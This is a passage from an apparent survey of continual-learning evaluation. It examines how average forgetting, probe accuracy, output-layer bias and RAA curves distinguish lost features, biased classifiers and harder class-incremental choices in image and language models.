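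By this score, fine-tuning was the most plastic method, and replay adapted more slowly to new tasks. Some of the difference in speed could come from the learning rate used for the ten adaptation steps, which differed between methods. On the 20 random CIFAR-100 tasks, it was 0.2 for fine-tuning, 0.1 for replay and 0.03 for DER++, a refinement of replay.

A sequence of 20 tasks requires 2,000 tests, 1,600 of them after a short round of extra training. The results also depend on the examples and number of steps used in that training. The main argument for ordinary accuracy is that a deployed model usually gets no extra training before it answers. Someone would have to know which task was coming, find labelled examples and retrain the model first. Inamdar and colleagues also tested each adapted network only on the task it had just been retrained on. A fine-tuned network might do well on each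 old task after brief retraining on it and still be unable to handle a mixture of them.

### Scores based on output probabilities

A classifier normally gives each class a probability and predicts the class with the highest. Accuracy depends only on that prediction. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proposes six scores that also use the probabilities. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

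In their example, two models must choose among four classes, and the first class is correct. Model A gives the classes probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, while model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy is zero for both. The confusion margin is 1 plus the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability. For model A this is 1 + 0.48 − 0.49 = 0.99, and for model B it is 1 + 0.05 − 0.70 = 0.35. The other five scores also separate the two models:

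| Score | Basis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion margin | Distance from the top answer | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label confidence | Probability of the correct class | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| True-label rank | Place of the correct class, every place counting equally | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | Place of the correct class on a logarithmic scale | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reciprocal rank | Place of the correct class, with most weight on the top places | 0.33 | 0 |
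| Normalised KL | Logarithm of the correct class's probability, with 0 for a uniform guess or worse | 0.47 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues trained a network with replay on five tasks of 20 CIFAR-100 classes each and calculated the scores for every class throughout training. In the 31 cases where accuracy on a class was 0%, the middle half of the confusion margins fell between 0.32 and 0.50, and one reached 0.85. Anwar and colleagues interpret such differences in margin as degrees of forgetting.

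Their other results suggest a different reading. In the same cases, the probability of the correct class was mostly between 0.00 and 0.01, so the confusion margin was almost exactly 1 minus the highest probability. The margin therefore varied mainly with the network's confidence in its wrong answers, which is weak evidence of what it remembered. A classifier that gives every class the same probability has a confusion margin of 1, the best possible score, without having learned anything.

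True-label rank is more informative here. Its median was 0.65 in these cases, compared with about 0.5 for a random ordering. But if the ranking covers all 100 classes from the start, as the definition implies, classes the network hasn't been trained on probably rank lowest. After two tasks, an old class could rank last among the 40 classes trained on and still score 0.61.

The scores did help in choosing which old images to replay. When Anwar and colleagues based the choice on how each class's log rank had changed over the last three epochs (passes through the training data), final accuracy was 41.1%. Using the change in accuracy instead gave 34.8%, because accuracy moves in jumps and its short-term trend is noisy. However, using the ordinary training loss also gave 41.1%, so this benefit doesn't require a new score.

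Probability-based scores take almost no extra computation during testing, but readers can't calculate them from a published accuracy table. They also depend on the network's overall confidence, so making all its probabilities more even changes the confusion margin without changing any answers. Someone who sees only the top answer gets a wrong one from both models, even though model A's was a near miss.

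## When accuracy falls, has the model forgotten?

Average forgetting records only that accuracy on old tasks has dropped, and its name suggests an explanation that may be wrong. A drop can have three causes:

- The network may have lost the internal features it used for the old task. Features are the values that the last hidden layer computes from an input, and the output layer turns them into a score for each class.
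- The features may survive, but the output layer may no longer use them properly, often because it has become biased towards recent classes.
- The choice may be harder, as Masana and colleagues objected, because the model must now also tell old classes from new ones that it never trained on together.

### Three networks that score 50%

*On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning* gives an example where colour separates the classes within each task and only shape separates the tasks. In a variation that can show all three causes, task 1 is to tell red circles from blue circles, and task 2 is to tell large squares from small squares. The circles come in both sizes and the squares in both colours.

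Suppose three networks classify every circle correctly after task 1. After task 2 they must choose among all four classes, and each gets only 50% of the circles right. Average forgetting is 50 points for all three, but for different reasons:

- **Lost colour.** Training on squares overwrote the feature that separated red from blue. The network recognises a circle but has to guess its colour.
- **Biased output layer.** The features still register colour, size and shape, but the output layer scores the square classes so highly that it labels half the circles as squares.
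- **Never learned shape.** Neither task required it. Shown a large red circle, the network can't tell whether the answer is "red circle" or "large square".

Two probes can distinguish these networks. Both freeze the network and train a new output layer on its features. A within-task probe trains only on circles and classifies them as red or blue. An all-class probe trains on data from both tasks and classifies each example into one of all four classes.

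| Network | Ordinary test | Within-task probe | All-class probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost colour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Biased output layer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Never learned shape | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Bias towards recent classes follows from the way classifiers train. Suppose the output layer adds an adjustable number b_c to the score of class c. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for b_c is p_c − y_c, where p_c is the probability that the network gives class c, and y_c is 1 if c is the right answer and 0 otherwise. While the network trains on squares alone, y_c is 0 for both circle classes on every image, so each step lowers their b_c by ηp_c, where η is the learning rate. For the output weights, *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, training on one task tilts a shared output layer towards the features that task needs and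 weakens its response to other features.

### What probes found in image classifiers

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used within-task probes to measure forgetting in a network's features. They point out that if the features only swapped places, the old output layer would fail completely even though no information was lost. A new output layer would work as well as the old one had.

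In one experiment, a network was fine-tuned on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe trained on its features at the end of the sequence reached 64.8% on that task. Lost features therefore seem to explain only about 17 points of the 61-point drop. Replay with the larger of two memories finished at 61.3% on the same task, and its probe reached 76.0%. It therefore led fine-tuning by 40 points in the ordinary test but by only 11 in the probe.

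In a shorter experiment with two CIFAR-10 tasks, accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, while the probe's accuracy fell only 5.7 points. Probes on earlier layers lost about a point of accuracy or improved slightly. All these tests were task-incremental, so the drops could not have come from having to choose among more classes.

The surviving features may have moved, so that the old output layer no longer matches them. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) also used task-incremental tests and found that this mismatch caused most of the lost accuracy. They kept the old output layer and rotated, shifted and uniformly rescaled the later features to match the original ones as closely as possible. This recovered about half of the accuracy that training a new output layer could recover. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses a small artificial model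 to track this kind of mismatch separately from two changes in the features themselves, which can become weaker or overlap more with one another.

Replay seems to protect features more easily than it protects the output layer. *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) found that a small memory was enough to keep old classes separable in the features, but the gap between probe and output accuracy closed only when the memory held nearly all the old data. The authors attribute this to the network packing the few stored images of each class tightly together. Many boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them misclassify other images from the same classes. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output layer.

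### Retraining the output layer of language models

The most detailed evidence comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*. They trained language models on sequences of 5 to 15 tasks, such as identifying the topic of a text or what a customer wants. They then measured each model in three ways:

- through the output layer it had trained along the way;
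- through a probe;
- through a test of the features that trains no classifier. The main version groups texts into clusters by their features, matches each cluster to a class, and counts how many texts are in the right cluster.

For fine-tuned models that generate text, backward transfer averaged −86.7 points at the output layer. With the probe, the same formula gave values close to zero for most models and methods, and with the clustering score it gave values in between. The change in the features was not always small, though. When Qwen3-0.6B learned one set of 15 tasks with a replay method called CLSER, output accuracy on old tasks fell by 94 points and the clustering score fell by 22.5.

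Kim and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, with everything else frozen. They did this for three models (Pythia-410M, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B) on five sequences of tasks. The table gives average accuracy after the last task. L2KD, LAMOL_KD and PCLL all replay artificial examples of old tasks and use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Joint training averaged 96.4%.

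| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | Share of gap to joint training recovered | Backward transfer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 11.1% | 74.7% | 74.6% | −87.8, −19.1 |
| L2KD | 40.7% | 95.6% | 98.5% | −42.8, −1.8 |
| LAMOL_KD | 40.6% | 94.1% | 96.0% | −62.4, −2.7 |
| PCLL | 41.6% | 94.5% | 96.6% | −61.5, −1.9 |

Retraining closed 54.8 points of the 55.7-point gap between L2KD and joint training. Fine-tuned models had a larger gap left after retraining, and its size depended on the dataset. They were within about a point of joint training on TACRED, where the task is to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related, but still about 44 points behind on FewRel, another dataset of this kind.

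Kim and colleagues stress that these figures measure what a new output layer could recover, not what the trained model does. The fine-tuned models as they stand would get 11.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% with a new output layer.

Before testing each task, Kim and colleagues retrained the output layer on that task's training data, and they restored the original weights after the test. The procedure is therefore close to a within-task probe, and the network that never learned shape would score 100% on it. Recovering 96 to 99% of the gap shows that the features can support each task separately, but not whether the original errors came from a biased output layer or from features that can't separate classes in different tasks.

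When they gave encoder models such as BERT the identity of the task, backward transfer at the output layer was close to zero. This suggests that much of the drop in the class-incremental tests came from competition between tasks. They also retrained a single output layer for all tasks seen so far, using roughly one example per class. In four runs with Llama-3.2-1B, this raised average accuracy from 35.9% to 59.7%, still well short of the accuracies in the table. The remaining gap could come from poor separation between tasks or from having so few examples. Training an all-class probe on the full data would help distinguish the two.

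### Recoverable doesn't have to mean remembered

A good probe score shows that the features are useful for an old task, but the network may not have learned them from that task. Kim and colleagues test KLDA-E, which fits a statistical classifier to the features of a pretrained model without updating the model. Its accuracy averages 95.1% across the same three models and five sequences, about the same as that of the three replay methods after retraining. So the features needed for these tasks were largely present before any continual learning began.

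Accuracy also depends on the classifier. SEQ*, which freezes the model after the first task and trains a simpler output layer, averages about 66%. Since KLDA-E's classifier is more powerful than an ordinary output layer, its 95.1% is not an exact baseline for the retrained models. Even so, fine-tuning's 74.7% could mean that training damaged features that were initially good.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, raised a similar objection to the earlier probe studies. They measure forgetting relative to what the network gained from training on a task:

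$$\text{Relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after training} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after training} - \text{accuracy just before}}$$

Suppose a task has five classes. Output accuracy is 20% before training on it, 84% just after and 22% at the end. A probe scores 70%, 84% and 71% at the same three points. The output lost 62 points and the probe only 13, but the output had gained 64 and the probe 14. Each lost more than 90% of its gain. (This is not the relative forgetting of Wang, Michel and colleagues, which divides by the peak accuracy and not by the gain.)

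Hess and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 19 tasks from Split MiniImageNet and found this pattern for all but the first few tasks, whose features seemed to survive much better. To find out why, they trained control networks on the same sequence, each skipping one of the first nine tasks. Just after training on a task, the ordinary network's probe accuracy on it was 12 to 23 points higher than the control's. By the end of the sequence, the difference was 0 to 2 points, so nearly everything the probe recovered could have come from the other tasks.

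Anthes and colleagues also considered this possibility. Probe accuracy on a task jumped when their network trained on it and stayed above its level before that training, so they concluded that the network had kept some of the new information. But accuracy before the task is a weaker baseline than the accuracy of a control network, because later tasks can keep improving features that the old task also uses. Tests of recovery from a few examples need a similar control.

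The lost features would also have been useful for other tasks. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and combined the copies' features. With the combined features, probe accuracy on a task that none of the copies had trained on improved by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Features that stay stable by hardly changing

A stable probe score can also come from a network that learns little. Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network first learned 500 classes and then five groups of 100, with 20 stored images for each old class. After every stage, they froze the features and trained a new output layer on the full data for all 1,000 classes, including those the network hadn't been trained on yet.

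The table shows some of Kim and Han's results. LUCIR and AFC penalise changes to features. DER (dynamically expandable representation, unrelated to DER++) adds a new feature network at each stage and keeps the old ones. "Frozen features" is a test method in which Kim and Han trained only the output layer after the first 500 classes.

| Method | Final accuracy, ordinary test | Probe after 500 classes | Probe after 1,000 classes |
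|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with stored images | 31.5% | 60.4% | 52.2% |
| LUCIR | 41.0% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| AFC | 59.0% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| Frozen features | 60.5% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| DER | 63.8% | 60.0% | 66.9% |
| Joint training | 70.8% | 60.4% | 70.8% |

Joint training improved the features by 10.4 points as the second 500 classes arrived. For LUCIR, AFC and three other methods, the change was between −0.3 and +1.0. These five methods avoided forgetting in the features but gained almost nothing from half of the dataset. Freezing the features gave a higher final accuracy than any existing method except DER.

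AFC finished 11.8 points behind joint training. A new output layer recovered 3.9 of those points, and the other 7.9 reflect weaker features. AFC had mostly failed to learn these features rather than forgotten them, since its probe accuracy hardly changed for any group of classes. LUCIR finished 29.8 points behind, but a new output layer recovered 21.8 of them. Fine-tuning did lose features, and its probe accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Starting with 500 classes favours stable methods because the network already has good general features, though DER's improvement shows that there was still something to learn.

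Kim and colleagues found a related pattern in language models when they compared backward transfer with the gain from training on each new task (the score just after training minus the score just before). Models and methods that gained more on new tasks tended to lose more on old ones when both were measured in the features. The correlation averaged −0.74 over 150 combinations of model, clustering method and scoring rule, and was negative in all of them. It averaged −0.13 at the output layer and −0.19 in the probe, with mixed signs.

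They warn that part of this correlation is built into the formulas. If x, y and z are the scores just before training on a task, just after, and at the end of the sequence, then the gain is y − x and backward transfer is z − y, so a high y raises the gain and lowers backward transfer. When the three scores have the same variance and are equally correlated with one another, the correlation between gain and backward transfer is −0.5 even if learning has no effect on forgetting. The value of −0.74 should therefore be compared with something like −0.5, not zero.

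Kim and colleagues reply that the output layer and the probe use the same formulas but do not show the same consistent pattern. This is a reasonable but incomplete answer, because the effect of the shared score depends on how much each of the three varies, which can differ between measures.

In one example, Kim and colleagues used a set of banking queries to compare ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA reduced the loss in the clustering score from 3.7 points to 1.9, but it also reduced the gain on new tasks from 6.1 points to 2.7. Output accuracy on old tasks would not have revealed this trade-off, because it fell by more than 82 points with both methods.

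### How much comes from the harder choice?

In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues measured the effect of having more classes to choose from by comparing average forgetting with cumulative forgetting, which excludes later classes from the possible answers. They trained with replay on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. After each task, they retrained the output layer on an equal number of stored images per class to reduce bias.

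| Stored images per class | Average forgetting | Cumulative forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

With 20 images per class, almost all of the drop in accuracy disappeared when the network no longer had to consider later classes. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting is not the main cause of poor class-incremental performance.

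The result is strong evidence that old classes remained distinguishable from one another, but the difference between the two columns reflects both added difficulty and any remaining bias towards later classes, which leaving those classes out hides. That bias is likely to be worse with only two stored images per class. Cumulative forgetting is also a lenient measure, because its score for the first two tasks as a group starts from accuracy after task 2. Any accuracy on task 1 lost while learning task 2 is already missing from that baseline, so the loss shows up only in the score for task 1 alone.

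They also tested how much networks suffer from not learning features that separate tasks, such as shape in the example with circles and squares. One version of the network compared each training image with all the classes seen so far. The other compared it only with classes from its own task, so it had no reason to learn features that separate tasks. Both versions then retrained the output layer on all classes. Final accuracy was as follows:

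| Old data available | Compared all classes | Compared classes within tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 images per class | 40.6% | 34.8% |
| All old images | 66.8% | 56.6% |

Learning to compare classes across tasks added about 10 points when replay used all the old images, and nearly 6 when it used 20 per class. Missing cross-task features therefore account for only 4 or 5 of the 26 points between the two scores in the middle column. The two networks that never compared classes across tasks also differ by the remaining 22 points. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggest that much of this difference comes from weak transfer between tasks. More old data improved accuracy within each task, and networks with better features for their own tasks were also better at recognising which task an image came from.

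### Splitting a drop into its causes

A researcher who has saved the network after each task can separate the causes with the two probes from the start of this comparison. Write w(k,j) for the accuracy of a within-task probe on task j after the network has trained on task k, and q(k,j) for the accuracy of an all-class probe. Ordinary accuracy is then

$$a(k,j) = w(k,j) - \big[w(k,j) - q(k,j)\big] - \big[q(k,j) - a(k,j)\big]$$

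The first term measures how well the features separate the old task's own classes. The first bracket is the accuracy lost when the model must use those features to choose among all classes, and the second is the accuracy lost by using the trained output layer instead of a new one. The changes in these three quantities between first learning a task and the end of the sequence add up to the drop in accuracy.

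The accumulator's accuracy on task 1 fell from 90% to 55%. Suppose both probes score 90% just after task 1, when there are only two classes, and that after task 5 the within-task probe scores 86% and the all-class probe 73%. Then, of the 35 points lost, 4 come from lost features (90 to 86), 13 from having to choose among more classes (86 to 73) and 18 from the output layer (73 to 55).

Two controls would make these figures easier to interpret. If a jointly trained network loses 6 points when it must choose among ten classes instead of two, then about 6 of the accumulator's 13 points may be unavoidable, and the other 7 probably reflect classes that the accumulator never learned to compare. If a network that skipped task 1 scores 85% on the within-task probe, the accumulator's 86% is little evidence that it remembers anything specific to task 1. The probes train only an output layer, so they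 take little computation, but they need labelled data from the old tasks. The controls require training additional networks.

The right response to a high average forgetting score depends on the cause. If features are disappearing, the network needs better protection for them or more replay during training. If the problem is in the output layer, average forgetting overstates the loss of knowledge, and retraining that layer on a balanced sample may be enough. If choosing among the classes has become harder, the network may need to train on old and new classes together to learn what separates them.

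The split can also differ between classes. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, gave every old class an equal share of the replay memory and still found large differences in forgetting. Each training step added a group of classes, and in 12% of steps the network largely forgot one old class while scoring slightly higher on another than when it first learned it. The best predictor of which classes were forgotten most was how poorly a class's stored images reproduced the output-layer gradients of its full training data. An average over classes would hide these differences, so a study that runs the two probes should also report their results for each class.

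## Does a flat curve mean failure and a rising curve success?

Michel and colleagues take a constant RAA as the sign of a failed trade-off and a rising RAA as the sign that a model is still accumulating knowledge. Some arithmetic shows how far each claim holds. With equal tasks, K times RAA_k is the sum of the model's accuracies on the tasks seen so far, and the change in that sum from one task to the next is

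$$K\,(RAA_k - RAA_{k-1}) = a(k,k) - \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\big[a(k-1,j) - a(k,j)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the accuracy on the new task. The second is the total accuracy that the old tasks lost while the model learned it. For the accumulator, the steps are:

| Task | Accuracy on new task | Total lost on old tasks | Net gain | Average loss per old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
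| 3 | 81 | 25 | 56 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 76 | 28 | 48 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 70 | 34 | 36 | 8.5 |

The accumulator's RAA rises at every step, but by less each time. Its net gain is 34 points smaller at task 5 than at task 2, with 15 points due to weaker learning and 19 to larger total losses on old tasks. The average loss per old task falls, so the total grows only because there are more old tasks.

This matters most in long sequences. With 50 old tasks, losing 1.6 points on each cancels 80% accuracy on a new one. A curve can therefore level off even though the model forgets very little of any single task at each step.

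Where the curve is flat, the accuracy on each new task equals the total accuracy lost on the old ones. The overwriter gains 100 points and loses 100, while the freezer neither gains nor loses any. On its fifth task, the guesser gains 10 points and loses 2.5 on each of the four earlier tasks.

### The same curve on a fixed test set

RAA counts tasks that haven't arrived as zero, so it equals the model's score on the full final test set if that set has the same number of images in each class and the model gets all images of unseen classes wrong.

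Researchers were plotting this curve six years before RAA was named. *CORe50* (Lomonaco and Maltoni, 2017) introduced a benchmark of short videos of 50 household objects. In its class-incremental version, a model learns ten objects first and then eight batches of five, and is tested on the full test set at every step. Lomonaco and Maltoni considered testing only on the objects seen so far, but the problem would then get harder with each batch, which would obscure the learning trend. They also considered letting the model reject unfamiliar objects. That would be more realistic, but the result at each step would depend on how readily the model rejects objects, which would make methods harder to compare.

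When batches have different numbers of classes, RAA matches the score on the full test set only if average accuracy weights each task by its number of classes. On CORe50, a perfect overwriter would score 20% on the full test set after the first batch and 10% after each later one. With unweighted average accuracy, its final RAA would be 11.1% instead of 10%, because the last batch counts as one of nine tasks but has only a tenth of the classes.

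Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, plotted curves for CIFAR-100 in ten batches, using both a fixed test set and a growing one. The methods ranked the same on both. On the fixed test set, synaptic intelligence, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Learning without Forgetting levelled off after six or seven batches, while three other methods, which train temporary output weights on each batch and then copy them into a permanent set, kept improving. On the growing test set, the general decline hid this difference. The experiment supports Michel and colleagues' practical point that a curve on a fixed test set can reveal a plateau that average accuracy hides.

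### What a flat curve rules out

If RAA stays flat from task m to the end of the sequence, the final average accuracy is

$$AA_K = RAA_m = \frac{m}{K}\,AA_m \le \frac{m}{K}$$

In Michel and colleagues' 100-task experiment, GDumb levelled off around task 25. If its curve was exactly flat from there, it finished with at most 25% accuracy, even if it had classified the first 50 classes perfectly. Replay levelled off around task 65, so its ceiling was 65% under the same assumption.

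A flat curve is therefore the strongest evidence of failure when it is flat from the start of a long sequence of equal tasks. Over 100 tasks, such a model can't finish above 1%. The evidence is weaker when the plateau comes late or the first task is large. For unequal tasks, final accuracy can't exceed C_m/C_K, the share of all classes the model had seen when the curve levelled off. If the first task has half the classes, a model whose curve is flat from the start can still finish with 50%.

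Masana and colleagues' results show how much the first task matters. They retested their fine-tuned and frozen networks with 2,000 stored images for replay. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, the fine-tuned network scored 37.9% and the frozen network 11.3%. When the first task had 50 classes and the next ten had five each, the frozen network scored slightly higher, with 39.8% against 39.0%. Learning few new features after the first task was a serious handicap when that task was small, but not when it contained half the classes.

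### Which side failed?

As the overwriter and the freezer showed, it takes average forgetting or learning accuracy to tell whether a model with a flat curve failed to remember or failed to learn. The published results of Masana and colleagues show how similar the two cases can look in practice. Multiplying their average accuracies on ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks by k/10 gives these values of RAA in per cent:

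| Method | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 9 | Task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Frozen features | 8.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning, old output weights fixed | 8.1 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Frozen features, old output weights fixed | 8.1 | 9.4 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Fine-tuning with 2,000 stored images | 8.1 | 18.5 | 34.8 | 37.9 |

The first two rows are nearly flat from task 3 onwards. The frozen network levels off just slightly below fine-tuning, even though only its output layer can change.

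Fine-tuning's flat, near-zero curve seems to reflect forgetting rather than the lack of plasticity that Michel and colleagues infer from it. They report that fine-tuning's RAF rose strongly, as one would expect if the network learned new tasks and then forgot them. A model that couldn't learn would have a low RAF to the end. After the last task, RAF equals average forgetting, which would be about 2 points for a random classifier on either of their benchmarks and at most 1 point for a model that learned only the first of 100 tasks.

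The CORe50 results fit this explanation too. Maltoni and Lomonaco found that plain fine-tuning scored 17 to 20% on the full test set after the first batch and about 9 to 10% after each later one, close to each batch's share of the classes. If all the correct answers came from the newest five objects, the network recognised at least 90% of their images. Its curve was low and flat because it forgot almost everything else.

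They confirmed this with confusion matrices, tables that show how often a model assigns images of each class to every class. For fine-tuning, nearly all the predictions fell in a vertical band that moved across the table to cover the newest classes. They recommend looking at the whole sequence of matrices, since low accuracy can come from poor learning or from forgetting. In one test of Learning without Forgetting, they protected old outputs with the same strength in every batch. With a weak setting, the network forgot too much in later batches, and with a strong one, it didn't learn the second to sixth batches properly.

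This distinction is easier to follow over time with average forgetting and the accuracy on each new task than with RAF, which rises even when average forgetting is constant.

### Why a curve might level off late

Replay's late plateau could have the same cause as GDumb's, a fixed memory shared among more and more classes. Replay had about 15 images per class by task 65 and 10 by task 100. This explanation is an inference, because Michel and colleagues didn't vary how the memory grew.

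A comparison by Masana and colleagues comes close to testing this. They fine-tuned networks on ten CIFAR-100 tasks with either a fixed memory of 2,000 images or a memory that grew by 20 images per class. Both memories held 2,000 images at the end, but the fixed one started with far more images per class. The table shows their average accuracies converted to RAA.

| Memory | RAA after task 2 | After task 5 | After task 10 | Gain per task, 2 to 5 | Gain per task, 5 to 10 |
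|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 13.1% | 25.9% | 37.9% | 4.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Growing | 10.0% | 19.5% | 34.6% | 3.2 points | 3.0 points |

With the growing memory, the curve was almost a straight line. With the fixed memory, it rose faster at first and then slowed, as expected if the shrinking number of images per class was limiting it. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for the longer sequence, because neither curve reached a plateau and these networks, unlike those of Michel and colleagues, could train on each task's images many times.

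The fixed memory gave higher accuracy at all three points, despite its more worrying curve. A curve can slow down because the model did unusually well early on.

Memory can't be the only cause of plateaus, because EWC stores no images and still levelled off in Maltoni and Lomonaco's tests. They suggest that a strongly protected network runs out of weights it can still change. On CORe50, CaffeNet, an older image network, seemed to reach its capacity after the first five or six batches, while GoogLeNet, a deeper network, continued to learn well with EWC. In one CaffeNet run, training too hard on the last batch produced a sharp vertical band in the confusion matrix, which means the network assigned many different objects to one or a few classes.

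If a network is running out of capacity, it should also have more trouble learning each new task. One way to check is with the batch-by-batch training accuracy used in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*. A decline in this accuracy across equally difficult tasks indicates a loss of plasticity. If it holds steady while RAA levels off, forgetting is the more likely cause.

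### Rising is a low bar

Even a tiny net gain makes RAA rise. A curve that goes from 20% to 22% over five tasks is rising, but the model still finishes with 22% accuracy.

Masana and colleagues report the average accuracy of eight methods that store no images of old classes, including fine-tuning with old output weights fixed, after tasks 2, 5 and 10. When these accuracies are converted to RAA, all eight methods improve from each point to the next. EWC goes from 8% to 11% to 13%, and Learning without Forgetting goes from 11% to 21% to 30%. Joint training finished at 66.3%. If a rising curve meant success, EWC would count as successful here, although it finished only about five points above ordinary fine-tuning.

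A rising accuracy curve can be worse than one that drops near the end. When Maltoni and Lomonaco trained GoogLeNet with Learning without Forgetting, its accuracy on the full CORe50 test set dropped by a few points over the last batches. They tried to prevent this by protecting old outputs more strongly. Accuracy then rose across all the batches but never exceeded 32%, so they went back to the earlier setting.

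One reason that RAA rises so easily is that chance exaggerates how much harder a test becomes when it has more classes. Lomonaco and Maltoni trained networks on all the CORe50 training data at once, either to recognise the ten categories of object or to identify the 50 individual objects. These are the results for two networks pretrained on other photographs:

| Classifier | 10 categories | 50 objects | Share of accuracy lost |
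|---|---|---|---|
| Random classifier | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| CaffeNet | 77.8% | 66.0% | 15% |
| VGG | 80.2% | 69.1% | 14% |

With five times as many possible answers, the random classifier lost 80% of its accuracy, but the trained networks lost only about 15%. VGG was 8 times as accurate as chance on categories and 35 times as accurate on objects, even though it made more mistakes on objects. A good classifier's RAA will rise steeply for the same reason. Much of the rise comes from dividing its accuracy by a chance level that falls much faster.

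The chance level also doesn't depend on which classes a task adds. Five cups are harder to tell apart than a cup, a ball, a can, a phone and a pair of scissors, but the random classifier is equally accurate on both sets. Lomonaco and Maltoni spread similar objects over different batches to make the benchmark slightly easier. This can change how a network's curve rises without changing the chance level. Masana and colleagues point out that the order of classes can also affect forgetting.

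### When the number of choices stays the same

A flat curve has the opposite interpretation in task-incremental learning. If each task has ten classes and the model knows which task a test image comes from, a random classifier scores 10% regardless of the number of tasks. Dividing average accuracy by this chance level therefore doesn't change the shape of the curve. A flat, high curve means the model has learned new tasks about as well as the old ones and retained what it learned.

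In tests by Masana and colleagues, Learning without Forgetting had an average accuracy of 72.0% after two tasks, 76.7% after five and 76.6% after ten when the task was given. The flat stretch between five and ten tasks is a good result. When the task was not given, average accuracy fell from 55.4% to 41.6% to 30.2%. Mistakenly applying the multiplier C_k/C_K to the task-incremental results would produce a steep rise from 14% to 77%, nearly all of it due to the multiplier.

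Neither extreme failure produces a flat, high curve here. If the freezer gets 100% on its first two-class task and guesses on the others, its average accuracy would fall from 100% to 60% over five tasks. An overwriter that gets 100% on its newest task and guesses on every old one would follow the same path.

A fall in accuracy is also easier to interpret, because the set of possible answers has not grown. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained networks on 20 CIFAR-100 tasks of five classes each, with the task identity given. They made the layers up to eight times as wide.

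| Width | Average accuracy | Average forgetting | Learning accuracy | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 37.3 | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| 2 | 49.7% | 34.9 | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| 4 | 53.8% | 33.8 | 83.9% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 59.7% | 29.4 | 87.5% | 84.8% |

All four networks learned new tasks about as well as joint training did, or better, so their low final accuracy comes from losses on old tasks. Wider networks lost less and learned new tasks at least as well. The losses could still come from an output layer that no longer fits the features, but they can't come from a growing number of choices.

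### Joint training as a stricter reference

A better test of a rising curve is to compare it with the curve for joint training, using the same network and the same classes at each step. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (2018) uses a score of this kind. It divides the learner's accuracy at each test by that of a model trained offline, then averages the ratios:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{\text{offline},t}}$$

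Here α_t is the learner's accuracy at test t, and T is the number of tests. A value of 1 means the learner matched the offline model on average. The individual ratios reveal a decline better than their average does, because good early results can keep the average high. The ratios also need no correction for chance, because the correction would multiply both models' accuracies by the same factor, C_k/C_K, which cancels.

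Comparing a rising curve with joint training can change how we interpret it. In the tests by Masana and colleagues, fine-tuning with 2,000 stored images reached an RAA of 37.9%, up from 8.1%, but its ratio to joint training fell from 1 to 0.57. The ratio starts at 1 because both methods train on the same data in the first task. The network was accumulating knowledge while falling behind joint training. The final ratio was 0.46 for Learning without Forgetting and 0.12 for plain fine-tuning.

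In 2017, Lomonaco and Maltoni similarly considered accuracy relative to joint training the most important result on CORe50, because a larger network can raise absolute accuracy without being any better at continual learning. This comparison only works if joint training uses the same network as the continual learner. Maltoni and Lomonaco note that their small CIFAR-100 network reaches about 51% when trained on all the data, while the larger ResNet-32 reaches about 68%. A continual learner that scores 35% therefore reaches 69% of the joint-training accuracy if it uses the first network, but only 51% if it uses the second.

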